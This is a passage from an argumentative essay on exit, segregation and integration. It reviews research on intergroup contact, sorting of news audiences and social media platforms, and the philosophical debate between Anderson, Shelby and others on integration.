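The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that excluded people may need to talk among themselves before they can argue with anyone else. In her view, subordinate groups in a single public forum have to use the dominant groups' terms and often struggle to express what is wrong. Her main example is the feminist movement of the late twentieth century, which had its own journals, bookstores, conferences and meeting places. Women there developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that had lacked a name, then brought them into general debate. Fraser called such groups "subaltern counterpublics" and admitted that some of them are undemocratic.

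The political theorist Jane Mansbridge found that fear of conflict kept some residents from taking part in New England town meetings. In *Using Power/Fighting Power* (1996), she recommended that people move back and forth between protected "enclaves", where they can develop ideas among allies, and wider settings where they have to defend them.

Experiments support the worry about mixed groups under some decision rules. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, varied the number of women in discussion groups and the rule for reaching a decision. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than men under majority rule, but not when the group had to be unanimous. Good rules can therefore provide some of the benefits that Fraser attributes to separate groups, though they can't give people the words for a complaint that nobody has yet expressed.

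Sunstein accepts much of this. In a later version of his argument, he conceded that people of low status often stay quiet in mixed groups, and that some ideas worth hearing would never emerge without a period of isolation. He also pointed out that separate groups can give society as a whole more arguments, even as each group hears a narrower share of them. Group polarization probably contributed to the movement against slavery, so becoming more extreme is not always a mistake. He still worries about groups whose members never have to face outsiders.

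### Separate groups and a place to meet

Fraser and Mansbridge defend a partial form of exit. A woman who joined a feminist group in the 1970s might spend Tuesday evening with allies and Wednesday at work with men who disagreed with her, and she remained a voter in the same city. Parents in a breakaway school district also gain an enclave while keeping their jobs and relatives outside it. But they no longer share a school board with the families they left, so they lose one of the places where they would have had to defend their views.

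Under exit-based pluralism, people form enclaves whenever they move to be with others like themselves, but nothing in Tiebout's model or Nozick's framework provides a place for members of different enclaves to meet. Nozick's communities compete for members, so an outsider's objection matters to them mainly if it makes people leave. A defender can reasonably reply that many disagreements, such as whether a school should be strict or built around projects, need no common forum once people live under different rules. But people who have moved apart still have to settle together the decisions that bind both communities, such as immigration law or state school funding.

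People can share a forum and still keep their separate communities. St. George is its own city, but voters across the parish and the state voted on its school district, so both sides had to explain to them how the change would affect pupils outside the district. No one had to meet an opponent, and a campaign is a poor substitute for a moderated discussion. But if only St. George's voters had decided, neither side would have had to make its case to the wider public.

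## What contact between groups does to prejudice

Living apart might also make racial and religious groups more hostile to each other, because their members rarely get to know one another. This worry rests on the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He thought contact between groups could reduce prejudice under certain conditions, which psychologists now usually list as four:

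- Members of the groups have equal status while they are together.
- They have a common goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A white office manager may see the same black cleaner every evening, but the two are not equals there and have no shared task. A white parent and a black parent who run a school fair together at the principal's request meet all four conditions. In the passage that Tufts University's *Intergroup contact* reproduces, Allport describes equal status and common goals as the basic requirements and says official support strengthens the effect.

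In an early test in 1951, Morton Deutsch and Mary Evans Collins compared two public housing projects in New York, where officials assigned apartments without regard to race, with two in Newark, where officials kept black and white families in separate buildings. According to Simply Psychology's *Intergroup Contact Hypothesis*, white residents of the mixed projects had far more everyday contact with their black neighbors and far better opinions of them. Because officials assigned the apartments, tolerant families did not simply pick the mixed buildings. But white families who objected could have turned down an apartment there, and the two cities may have differed in other ways.

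### Why the estimates have shrunk

Researchers usually report the effect of contact in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Suppose half of a town's white residents would welcome a black neighbor. When yes-or-no answers split evenly, their standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would raise the share by 20 points, to 70 percent. The table converts the average effects from four reviews this way.

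| Review | Evidence | Average effect (standard deviations) | A share of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515 studies, few of them experiments | 0.43 | 71.5% |
| Paluck and colleagues (2019) | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39 | 69.5% |
| Clochard (2024) | 44 papers, extending the previous set | 0.22 | 61% |
| Lowe (2025) | 25 experiments registered in advance | 0.08 | 54% |

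Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice, toward the people someone meets and toward their whole group. It seemed to help even when Allport's conditions were missing, though somewhat less. But most of the studies they reviewed compared people who already had different amounts of contact, and people who like another group are more likely to seek out its members.

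*The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (2019) includes only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The average effect was almost as large as before, but Paluck, Green and Green doubted it for three reasons. The effects were substantially weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. The less precise experiments found larger effects. And the three experiments whose researchers published their analysis plans beforehand had an average effect of only 0.016.

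The second pattern would appear if disappointing results went unpublished. A small experiment with a standard error of 0.2 needs an estimate of about 0.39 to be statistically significant, while a larger one with a standard error of 0.05 needs only about 0.1. If journals prefer significant results, the small experiments they publish will show large effects even when the true effect is small.

To avoid this problem, the economist Matt Lowe searched public registries where researchers record an experiment's design and main outcomes before they run it (*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, 2025). He found results for 41 of the 53 experiments that qualified, with nearly 40,000 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named as primary. The average effect was 0.08 in the 25 experiments that isolated contact, and 0.13 in programs that combined contact with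 something else, such as job training. If the 12 experiments whose results he couldn't find were mostly failures, the true averages are lower.

None of Lowe's 41 experiments concerned race relations in the United States, where most of the evidence on segregation comes from. The best recent estimate of the effect of contact on prejudice therefore comes from studies of other divisions, such as caste, religion, immigration and party.

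### Mixed teams in Iraq and India

In 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, in northern Iraq, and drove about 100,000 Christians out of the area. Many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested whether playing on the same team could improve relations. She recruited 42 amateur Christian soccer teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. She paired teams with similar scores on how much their players felt they had in common with Sunni Arabs, then randomly chose which team in each pair received Muslims and which received more Christians. The Muslim players had also fled the Islamic State. The teams shared a goal and had to cooperate, and local Christian leaders endorsed the leagues, so Allport's conditions largely held.

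| Christian players' behavior or attitude | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Would not mind joining a mixed team next season | +13 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Trained with Muslims six months after the league | +49 points |
| Came to a dinner with Muslim players and their families | None detectable |
| Used a free voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | None detectable |
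| Gave their $1 survey payment to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | None detectable |
| Felt comfortable with Muslims as neighbors | None detectable |

Some of the 49-point effect probably comes from teammates who kept playing together. Mousa points out that 15 percent of the mixed teams recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighborhood, so this does not explain the whole effect. Players on mixed teams also agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, but this did not change what they thought of Muslims as neighbors.

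The results for teammates and strangers differ partly because voting to honor a player takes less effort than driving 40 minutes to eat in Mosul. The sample, 183 to 459 players depending on the outcome, was also too small to rule out modest effects on strangers. Players on teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers, but Mousa had not planned that comparison in advance.

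Lowe ran a similar experiment with cricket leagues in India, where caste, a hereditary social rank, still influences whom people befriend. He randomly assigned men to single-caste teams, mixed-caste teams or a control group that did not play. He also randomized each team's opponents, to compare cooperating with men of other castes and competing against them. Players whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 percent more men of other castes for a future match. They also traded more and made more friends with men of other castes who had not been on their team. Facing opponents from other castes seemed to have the opposite effect, though the estimates were imprecise.

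Lowe also paid some teams for joint results and others for individual performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete. Mixed teams improved relations about equally under both schemes. This supports the condition of a common goal more than the condition of full cooperation. The gains reached further than in Iraq, but only to other men in the village. Lowe did not find that players behaved differently toward other castes in general.

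### Good conditions, small effects

Other experiments have the same difficulty. Six of those in Lowe's review measured reactions both to the people participants had met and to the wider group, and contact improved reactions to the wider group less. Even experiments that put people together in person, met all four of Allport's conditions and lasted at least four hours had an average effect of only about 0.05.

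In Norway, researchers randomly assigned soldiers to rooms for an eight-week boot camp, where they had equal rank, shared tasks and strict authority over them. Soldiers who lived with ethnic minority soldiers had a better opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In Hungarian schools, randomly seating pupils next to classmates of another ethnic group did not change friendships or discrimination after several hundred hours together. In the same schools, though, year groups with more Roma pupils had more friendships between ethnic groups, which suggests that a school's ethnic mix can matter more than who sits next to whom.

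A trial in India compared deep contact, in which Hindus worked with the same Muslim for six days, with broad contact, in which they worked with a different Muslim each day. Deep contact created more social and economic ties, but only broad contact changed beliefs about Muslims in general. One reason may be that people dismiss a single good colleague as an exception. Neither kind of contact changed how participants treated Muslims they had not met.

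Experiments with online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person ones. Six of the seven online experiments were between supporters of opposing parties, like the conversations between Democrats and Republicans described earlier. The effects may be larger because texting makes people less anxious, but also because participants guess what the researchers want to hear. Contact between partisans may therefore look more effective than contact between ethnic groups partly because of how researchers study it.

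*Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* (Phillips, 2026), a podcast interview with Lowe, describes the effects of contact as small but consistently positive. "Consistently" is too strong, since Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programs would make relations worse, even when they meet Allport's conditions. Two weeks after a support program for Lebanese and Syrian teenagers, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The drop in attendance came from the Lebanese, the dominant group, who may have had enough of such contact for a while.

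### Proximity without cooperation

Most contact between neighbors is brief and silent, such as passing on the street or waiting for the same train. The political scientist Ryan Enos tested this kind of contact in *Causal effect of intergroup contact on exclusionary attitudes* (2014). He sent pairs of Spanish speakers to commuter stations in mostly white Boston suburbs at the same time each weekday for up to two weeks. Commuters who had waited near them became more supportive of excluding immigrants than commuters who had not. The reaction was weaker after ten days than after three, so familiarity may have begun to reduce it. The sample was small, and the experiment was too short to show how longer contact would affect attitudes.

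*Does Exposure to the Refugee Crisis Make Natives More Hostile?* (2019), by Hangartner and colleagues, compared Greek islands close to Turkey, where large numbers of refugees landed, with similar islands slightly farther away. Residents of the closer islands became lastingly more hostile to refugees, immigrants and Muslims, although most refugees only passed through and few residents would have worked with one.

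In *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), the political scientist Robert Putnam used a survey of about 30,000 Americans and found that people in more diverse neighborhoods trusted their neighbors less, including neighbors of their own race. They also had fewer friends and volunteered less. He said that people in diverse places "hunker down", withdrawing from everyone, but he found little sign of greater hostility between groups. He expected the withdrawal to fade as newcomers and natives developed a shared identity.

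Defenders of exit could use this finding to argue that, if diversity reduces trust, separating groups would raise trust. Putnam measured a neighborhood's diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different groups, and that chance is lower on average when the groups live apart.

But the evidence for a large effect is weak. Maria Abascal and Delia Baldassarri reanalyzed the same survey in *Love Thy Neighbor?* (2015) and attributed much of the pattern to who lives in diverse neighborhoods, because Black and Hispanic Americans make up a larger share of them and report less trust wherever they live. White residents who lived near more people of other races did report less trust. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (2020) and found a negative relationship between diversity and trust that was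 small on average and stronger for trust in neighbors. Most of these studies are correlational, so they can't establish that diversity itself lowers trust. In *Segregation and Mistrust* (2012), Eric Uslaner blames segregation instead, because people in a diverse but divided city rarely get to know the other groups.

The sizes of the groups may matter too. Lowe describes a study of an Indonesian program that moved families into new communities with different ethnic mixes. Families were more likely to adopt the national language at home, a sign of integration, in communities with many small groups than in those with a few large ones. A city can therefore reduce segregation and still end up with a few large groups, the mix less favorable to integration.

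### Childhood neighbors and classmates

Experiments that last a few weeks may miss how years of living near another group affect children. In *Childhood cross-ethnic exposure predicts political behavior seven decades later* (2021), Jacob Brown, Enos and two coauthors matched men in the 1940 census to recent voter records. White men who had grown up with black neighbors were more likely to be registered Democrats more than 70 years later. White parents who accepted black neighbors may have raised more liberal sons anyway, so the neighbors may not explain the whole difference.

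*The Long-Run Effects of School Racial Diversity on Political Identity* (Billings, Chyn and Haggag, 2020) has a stronger design. Charlotte, North Carolina, redrew its school attendance boundaries in 2002 after court-ordered busing ended, which sent children in the same neighborhood to different schools. White pupils whose assigned school had 10 percentage points more minority pupils were about 12 percent less likely to register as Republicans as adults. But party registration is an indirect sign of racial attitudes, because pupils may have picked up their classmates' politics without changing their view of another race.

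In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019), Gautam Rao directly measured behavior toward another group. Elite private schools in Delhi had to reserve places for poor children. Wealthy pupils who had poor classmates became more generous and less likely to discriminate against poor children when picking teammates for a race. Mousa lists Rao's study and the Charlotte one, both of which took place in schools over years, as exceptions to the general finding that the effects of contact do not extend beyond the people involved.

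### What separation takes away

Ending segregation in a neighborhood would bring members of different groups to live near each other, which can make relations worse at first. It would also let more of them cooperate. Suppose each of the 250 households in the first tract of the four-tract city sends one player to a local soccer league with 25 teams of ten. Only 10 players are from group B, so at least 15 teams have none. If the groups were spread evenly across the tracts, 50 players would be from group B, enough for two on every team.

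The number of people who have contact matters more if its benefits mostly stay with the people someone has met. A program that puts a few hundred people on mixed teams will do little for everyone else, so most people would need contact of their own. Schools and workplaces can provide that at low cost, but only if both groups attend them. When a mostly white town leaves its school district, pupils from both groups lose a place where they would have worked together, and no single school board can arrange that contact any longer.

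Defenders of exit can fairly answer that this loss is modest, because the average effect of contact is small and time spent only among one's own group does not seem to do much damage. In the five experiments that compared such time with no program, Lowe found no sign that it raised prejudice on average, although one program in Nigeria made participants favor their own religion more. Communities that live apart could also run joint sports leagues or exchange programs, though the people most hostile to the other group would be the least likely to sign up.

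Free exit may also keep some contact from becoming friendly. In Enos's experiment, hostility was strongest in the first days, and the commuters kept taking their usual trains. But a family that reacts the same way to new neighbors can move, and in neighborhoods near a tipping point, enough white residents left or stayed away to change the mix. Nobody has measured how many of those families would have come to like their neighbors if they had stayed.

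## Sorted audiences in the news and on social media

If free exit separates people by their views, the effect should be easiest to see in news audiences, where leaving takes little effort. A reader who dislikes a newspaper can cancel it in a minute, or keep it and read another one as well, while a family that leaves a town has to sell a house and change schools.

Readers prefer news that agrees with them, and researchers call the habit of choosing such news selective exposure. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared the language of American newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Newspapers adjusted their slant to their readers' preferences, which accounted for about 20 percent of the differences in slant between papers, far more than ownership did.

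*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen 2020) distinguishes two situations that selective exposure can leave people in. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear other relevant views, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, they hear of other views but have learned to distrust whoever holds them. Someone who reads only one newspaper may never have heard the case against rent control. If the newspaper has also taught him that landlords pay everyone who makes that case, he will dismiss it when he hears it. Exposure to the other side can therefore end an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

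### How divided audiences are

Gentzkow and Shapiro's isolation index is the gap between conservatives' and liberals' average exposure to conservatives. They calculated it for news in 2007 to 2009 and for the people respondents said they knew in 2006.

| Source of news or contact | Isolation index (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
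| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Random encounters within a ZIP code | 9.4 |
| Coworkers | 16.8 |
| Neighbors | 18.7 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

These figures come from a 2010 draft. The Benton Institute's *Matthew Gentzkow*, a page summarizing the economist's work, gives slightly higher figures for magazines and local newspapers and the same figure for online news.

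Online audiences were less divided than the variety of websites would suggest, for two reasons. First, most people read the same few sites. The four largest received more than half of all visits, and their audiences were fairly mixed. The index was 21.3 for sites outside the top fifty, but few people visited them. Second, the people who did visit smaller sites also read others. Visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site. Someone who got all their news from the Fox News site would have had a more conservative news diet than 99 percent of online news readers.

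The comparison with friends and family is weaker than it looks because respondents counted only acquaintances they were fairly sure were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. An office with three strong conservatives, one strong liberal and forty moderates would count as 75 percent conservative. Zuckerman (2010), in *the partisan internet and the wider world*, objects that online segregation looks small only when compared with how isolated people believe they are in daily life. He also notes that Yahoo News and AOL News were often the home pages that internet providers had set for their customers. Without those two sites, the online index rises to 11.3, higher than for any medium in the table. That is arguably the better figure for a test of exit, since it leaves out pages that many people never chose.

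In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues studied the political news that 208 million American Facebook users could have seen, did see and engaged with around the 2020 election. They found that ideological segregation was high in the news users could have seen, higher in the news they did see, and highest in the news they engaged with. Conservatives were also the only audience for a substantial part of the news.

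González-Bailón and colleagues concluded that Facebook's ranking of posts added to the segregation. A letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), disputes this for the sample and period they studied. A related post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, notes that in another of the 2020 studies the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. If so, much of the separation probably comes from whom people choose to follow, which is closer to exit than to sorting by Facebook.

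The post also argues that older studies understated segregation because they counted websites rather than articles, so they missed conservatives and liberals who read different articles in the same newspaper. Gentzkow and Shapiro had checked for this by looking at two days each dominated by one event, the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007 and the 2008 election, when most readers were presumably following the same story. The index was no higher than usual on those days. But two days of web browsing in the 2000s can't rule out the problem for articles that friends share with each other.

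### Changing what people see

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested whether a like-minded feed affects opinions. Academics ran the study with Facebook's parent company, Meta, on terms that barred Meta from censoring the findings, according to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023). The median American Facebook user got about half of their content from like-minded sources and 15 percent from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got at least three-quarters from like-minded sources.

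The experiment covered 23,377 users who agreed to take part. From September to December 2020, Facebook showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources. The table converts the published percentages into posts per day.

| Source's politics | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 | 92 |
| Opposing | 55 | 71 |
| Neither | 68 | 92 |

Showing people fewer like-minded posts had no measurable effect on how they felt about the parties, how extreme their opinions were or whether they believed false claims. They saw less uncivil content, but they engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts that remained, which partly offset the cut in those posts. Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or switched people to a chronological feed, did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims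 that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

Broockman and Kalla, also political scientists, did find an effect with television. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, and offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN in September 2020. Participants had reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent called themselves Republicans, according to CJR (2022). The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took regular quizzes on it, Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports. TheWrap's *Researchers Paid Fox News Viewers to Watch CNN* reports that many changed their views on issues such as COVID and voting by mail. The published article's title, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, is a more modest description of the result.

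The Facebook study was about thirty times as large as Broockman and Kalla's, so sample size cannot explain why it found no effect. The two experiments changed different things. Nyhan's participants lost 51 like-minded posts a day but gained only 16 from the other side, and the posts could be about anything. Broockman and Kalla's participants gained about 25 hours of news over the month. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that networks report information selectively, depending on whether it helps their side. They call this partisan coverage filtering, and it produced the effect they found. A heavy Fox viewer who watches CNN may therefore learn new facts, while a typical Facebook user, who already sees some of both sides, has less to learn.

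The payment and quizzes also made people pay attention, which nobody scrolling through a feed has to do. The experiments measured different outcomes too, and it is easier to change what someone thinks about voting by mail in a month when it is in the news than how they feel about a party they have supported for decades. These differences would all push the results in the same direction, so we cannot tell from the two experiments which mattered most. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes the researchers as saying they never told the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, so the experiment tested adding a source rather than replacing one.

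In Nguyen's terms, many of the Fox viewers seem to have been in a bubble. If they had been in an echo chamber, CNN's reports should have left them unmoved or more suspicious. But viewers who completely distrusted CNN might have refused the offer. Distrust may come partly from unfamiliarity. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala found that partisans were hostile to outlets they rarely encountered, and argue that seeing those outlets can correct partisans' stereotypes of them.

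Without payment, few heavy viewers would have made the switch. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives. He and David Rothschild found that partisan television diets were more one-sided and more persistent than online ones. This seems inconsistent with cable's index of 3.3, but Gentzkow and Shapiro's television data are from 2007 and 2008 and count days of viewing, which gives too little weight to people who leave one channel on all evening.

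Even so, social media seems unlikely to be a main cause of polarization in the country as a whole. A study summarized by the Benton Institute combined nine measures of polarization and found that polarization had grown most among the Americans least likely to use the internet. Eight of the nine measures rose more among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39.

### When the audience leaves the platform

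Changing social networks resembles leaving a town more than any other media choice does. Users write what other users read, so those who stay lose the leaver's posts, whereas cancelling a newspaper only slightly reduces its revenue. Leaving a network is also harder, because the leaver loses their followers unless the followers move too.

*Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine platforms during the 2020 election. It scored news sites from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right), using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and gave each user the average score of the sites they linked to. The variance of users' scores, which measures the range of views, would be 0 if all users had the same score and 0.25 if half were at −0.5 and half at +0.5.

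| Platform, 2020 | Variance of users' scores | Links to sources rated questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.16 | 16% |
| Facebook | 0.16 | 15% |
| Voat | 0.10 | 42% |
| Gab | 0.06 | 65% |
| Parler | 0.06 | 63% |
| Scored | 0.04 | 78% |
| Reddit | 0.04 | 3% |

Gab and Parler resembled Twitter in design but moderated posts much less, and Voat and Scored were similar alternatives to Reddit. All four leaned right. Di Martino and colleagues call such sites "echo platforms" and consider Reddit close to a left-leaning one. However, their Reddit data come only from the r/Politics forum, so they do not describe the whole site. The label "questionable" is also broad, covering Fox News as well as conspiracy sites.

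Some users of these platforms had been forced off the larger ones. Reddit banned a forum of nearly 800,000 Trump supporters in June 2020, and Scored and Voat took in communities that Reddit had expelled. A wider range also does not always mean more open argument. Voat's variance is higher partly because its users linked to many left-leaning sites, but about 90 percent of those links came from six forums, most of them associated with the far right or with conspiracy theories. Di Martino and colleagues suspect that people posted them in mockery. If so, Voat was an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense even though its users could see the other side's views.

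After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, many left-leaning users moved to Bluesky, a similar service. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, found that the share of X's news links going to left and left-center sites fell from 64 percent in 2020 to 44 percent in 2024. The share going to questionable sources rose from 18 to 30 percent. On Bluesky that share was 3 percent, and on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, it was 80 percent.

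Few of the people who stayed on X changed sides. Among 6,786 who posted regularly in both 2020 and 2024, 96 percent of those on the left and 87 percent of those on the right stayed on the same side. X's shift to the right therefore probably reflects a change in who was posting. Together, the users of X and Bluesky in 2024 had roughly the same spread of views as Twitter's users in 2020. The news sites that users engaged with were also closer to the old Twitter's on Bluesky than on X.

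This is good but indirect evidence of sorting, because Di Martino and colleagues did not follow individuals from one platform to the other. Their sample for X has 1.5 million rated links in 2024, compared with 70 million in 2020, and other researchers had collected the two sets of posts, so part of the change may come from how the posts were gathered. Di Martino and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the change.

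The range of views narrowed more for the leavers than for the stayers. About 7 percent of Bluesky's rated links went to sites right of center, and these links received a less than proportionate share of engagement. X became more evenly balanced between left and right, but one platform can become more balanced even when people overall are more separated. Suppose 60 liberals and 40 conservatives use one platform, and 30 of the liberals leave for another. The first platform is now closer to even, with 30 liberals and 40 conservatives. But the isolation index across the two platforms has risen from 0 to about 0.29, because half the liberals no longer meet any conservatives.

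Neither study examined how people wrote to each other, so we don't know whether the tone changed on either platform. In the Facebook experiment, people saw less incivility when they saw fewer like-minded sources, which is one reason to doubt that those who left found a more civil platform.

### Sources that write for one reader

Gentzkow and Shapiro expected online segregation to stay low because good reporting is expensive and pays only if it reaches a large audience. They added that no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. AI systems can now do that at almost no cost, so one of Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasons for optimism no longer holds. Gathering the facts is still expensive, so AI answers with different slants may still be based on the same reporting.

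The experiments carry over only in part. Facebook's null result concerns a modest change to a feed that already mixed several kinds of source, so it is weak evidence about people who get most of their answers from one. The Fox result is more relevant, because it suggests that omitted facts matter and that people learn them when another source supplies them. But those viewers knew they were watching CNN and could judge it accordingly. A reader whose answers are written for them alone can compare them only by asking a different system, and may not know that anything is missing.

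## Whether these costs justify limiting exit

Someone who cancels a newspaper owes nothing to its other readers, but leaving a town or school district is harder to judge because neighbors share taxes, schools and votes. The critics' fifth premise is that leavers do not bear the losses they cause, so people do not consent to those losses simply by moving or staying. Some losses are clear, such as a higher tax rate for families left behind by a secession, but the evidence that departures harm the children who stay is more indirect.

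People can suffer a real loss without being wronged. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street, but few people think he has a right to stop her. To justify limits on exit, critics have to show that the people who stay had a claim to what they lost.

### Anderson's case for integration

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the fullest case for such a claim in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010). She writes about black and white Americans, and her argument has four steps:

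1. Segregation keeps opportunities unequal. It cuts black Americans off from good public services, from credit and from acquaintances who know about jobs, and it reinforces stereotypes about them.
2. Each group knows its own circumstances better than other groups do. Officials from a segregated elite therefore know too little about poorer citizens. They may cut a bus route without realizing that hundreds of people take it to work.
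3. In a democracy, officials must understand and answer to all citizens.
4. They can do so only if members of different groups work together as equals. It is not enough for public offices to be open to everyone on fair terms. People from all the groups must actually hold them.

Anderson concludes that justice requires integration. Merry (2013), in *Book review*, lists her four stages of integration: ending legal segregation, mixing neighborhoods, mixing institutions such as schools and workplaces, and mixing informal social life.

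There is good evidence that segregation makes opportunities unequal, including Ananat's finding that it raised poverty among black residents. But Anderson also has to rule out the simpler remedy of spending more in the places where poor people already live. In a lecture reported in University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, she called equal investment in segregated schools and neighborhoods an illusory remedy without integration. That is too strong, because the state school finance reforms after 1990 helped low-income districts without requiring them to mix pupils.

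In *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, Krishnamurthy doubts that one group can easily pass its knowledge to another. She supported breastfeeding rights before she had a child but understood their importance only after nursing her daughter. People also find it hard to listen to those very different from them. Anderson's example of successful teaching is the 1963 civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, which led to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But the demonstrators came from a segregated community and drew on its churches and organizations. Birmingham is therefore also evidence that a separate group can teach the rest of the country, although many demonstrators went to jail in the process.

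The argument about officials supports integrating public offices more strongly than it supports integrating neighborhoods. Merry finds Anderson's evidence on mixed juries, police forces and the military compelling, but he thinks her evidence on schools is heavily contested. A state can also have a mixed legislature without mixed neighborhoods. Black candidates have often won seats because mapmakers drew districts around black neighborhoods.

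Merry worries that Anderson lets social justice override freedom of association and asks whether governments should tell citizens where to live. None of the proposals he lists would do that. They include vouchers that help families rent in middle-class neighborhoods, an end to zoning that keeps poorer people out, integrated voting districts and more affirmative action. They put duties on governments and institutions, and families could still move away.

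### Living together by choice

Suppose a black neighborhood and a white one had equally good schools, safe streets and access to jobs, and their residents liked living apart. Anderson would still object, because officials from one would know too little about the other. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young would not, because her objection to segregation in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) was that it gives some groups worse places to live and fewer opportunities. *Rethinking the Integration Paradigm of Racial Justice* (Shrage 2020) quotes her alternative, "differentiated solidarity", which allows people to live near others like themselves as long as they do not exclude anyone or hoard benefits.

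Young also criticized integration programs because they usually move a few black families into white neighborhoods, which disrupts those families' lives but hardly affects their new neighbors. If a program fails, people tend to blame the families. Even if it succeeds, most residents of segregated neighborhoods are no better off.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby develops these objections in *Dark Ghettos* (2016). If a poor black family has a voucher it can use only in a mostly white suburb, then to get a decent school it has to give up its church and the grandmother who minds the children, and perhaps live among hostile neighbors. Madva explains in *Integration, Community, and the Medical Model of Social Injustice* that Shelby thinks every citizen is entitled to decent schools and services, so it is unjust to provide them only to people who agree to move. His "egalitarian pluralism" would spend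 more in poor neighborhoods and leave residents free to stay or go.

Other critics see costs to integration even when nobody has to move. James (2013), a black philosopher at a mostly white university, writes in *The Burdens of Integration* that, in her experience, people use their friendships with a few black colleagues as proof that they have no prejudice, while the institution stays the same. Matthew, in *Racial Integration and Devaluation*, argues that black people should reject integration because it would lead them to absorb more of the low value others place on them. By contrast, Stanley (2014), in *Toward a reconciliation of integration and racial solidarity*, treats integration as a gradual process that can include strong racial solidarity.

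Shrage replies that residential integration programs have aimed to widen black families' choices rather than to make anyone move. In 1951 her parents, who had almost no savings, bought a house in Levittown, New York, with no down payment. The builder would not sell to a black police officer and his wife, a teacher, who also wanted to live there. Shrage thinks Shelby concentrates on what victims of segregation may do and says too little about what its beneficiaries must do.

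Shelby argues persuasively that poor black families have no duty to move. His argument does not remove a rich suburb's duty to let them in, and he does not claim that it does. Madva notes that Shelby supports enforcing laws against housing discrimination and removing zoning rules that keep apartments out of wealthy suburbs. Many integrationists also favor investment in poor neighborhoods. Madva thinks both Shelby and Anderson are more confident than the evidence allows, and suggests testing many small programs before expanding the best ones.

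### What defenders of exit can answer

Nozick, whose framework lets people join and leave communities freely, argued that a choice can be voluntary even when other people's choices have left few options. Suppose 26 women and 26 men want to marry, and everyone ranks the members of the other sex in the same order. The two people at the top marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary, because the other couples had a right to marry as they did.

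This is a good answer to someone who has lost only their neighbors' company. It works only if the leavers had a right to everything they took with them. A family has a right to sell its house and move, but it does not own a school district boundary or the power to keep a shopping mall's sales tax revenue inside a new city. State law creates both, so a state can attach conditions to them without stopping anyone from moving. Kukathas would allow associations to make their own rules with little outside interference, but a suburb that uses state courts to enforce its zoning already depends on outside help.

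The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Free to Move* (2020) that people choose better when they move than when they vote. An American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, so most voters had little reason to study the candidates. A family choosing a town gets to live in the one it picks, so it has good reason to compare towns carefully. Somin's main example is the migration of black southerners to northern cities. Many had little schooling, but they learned about wages and conditions from relatives and newspapers, and they acted on what they learned.

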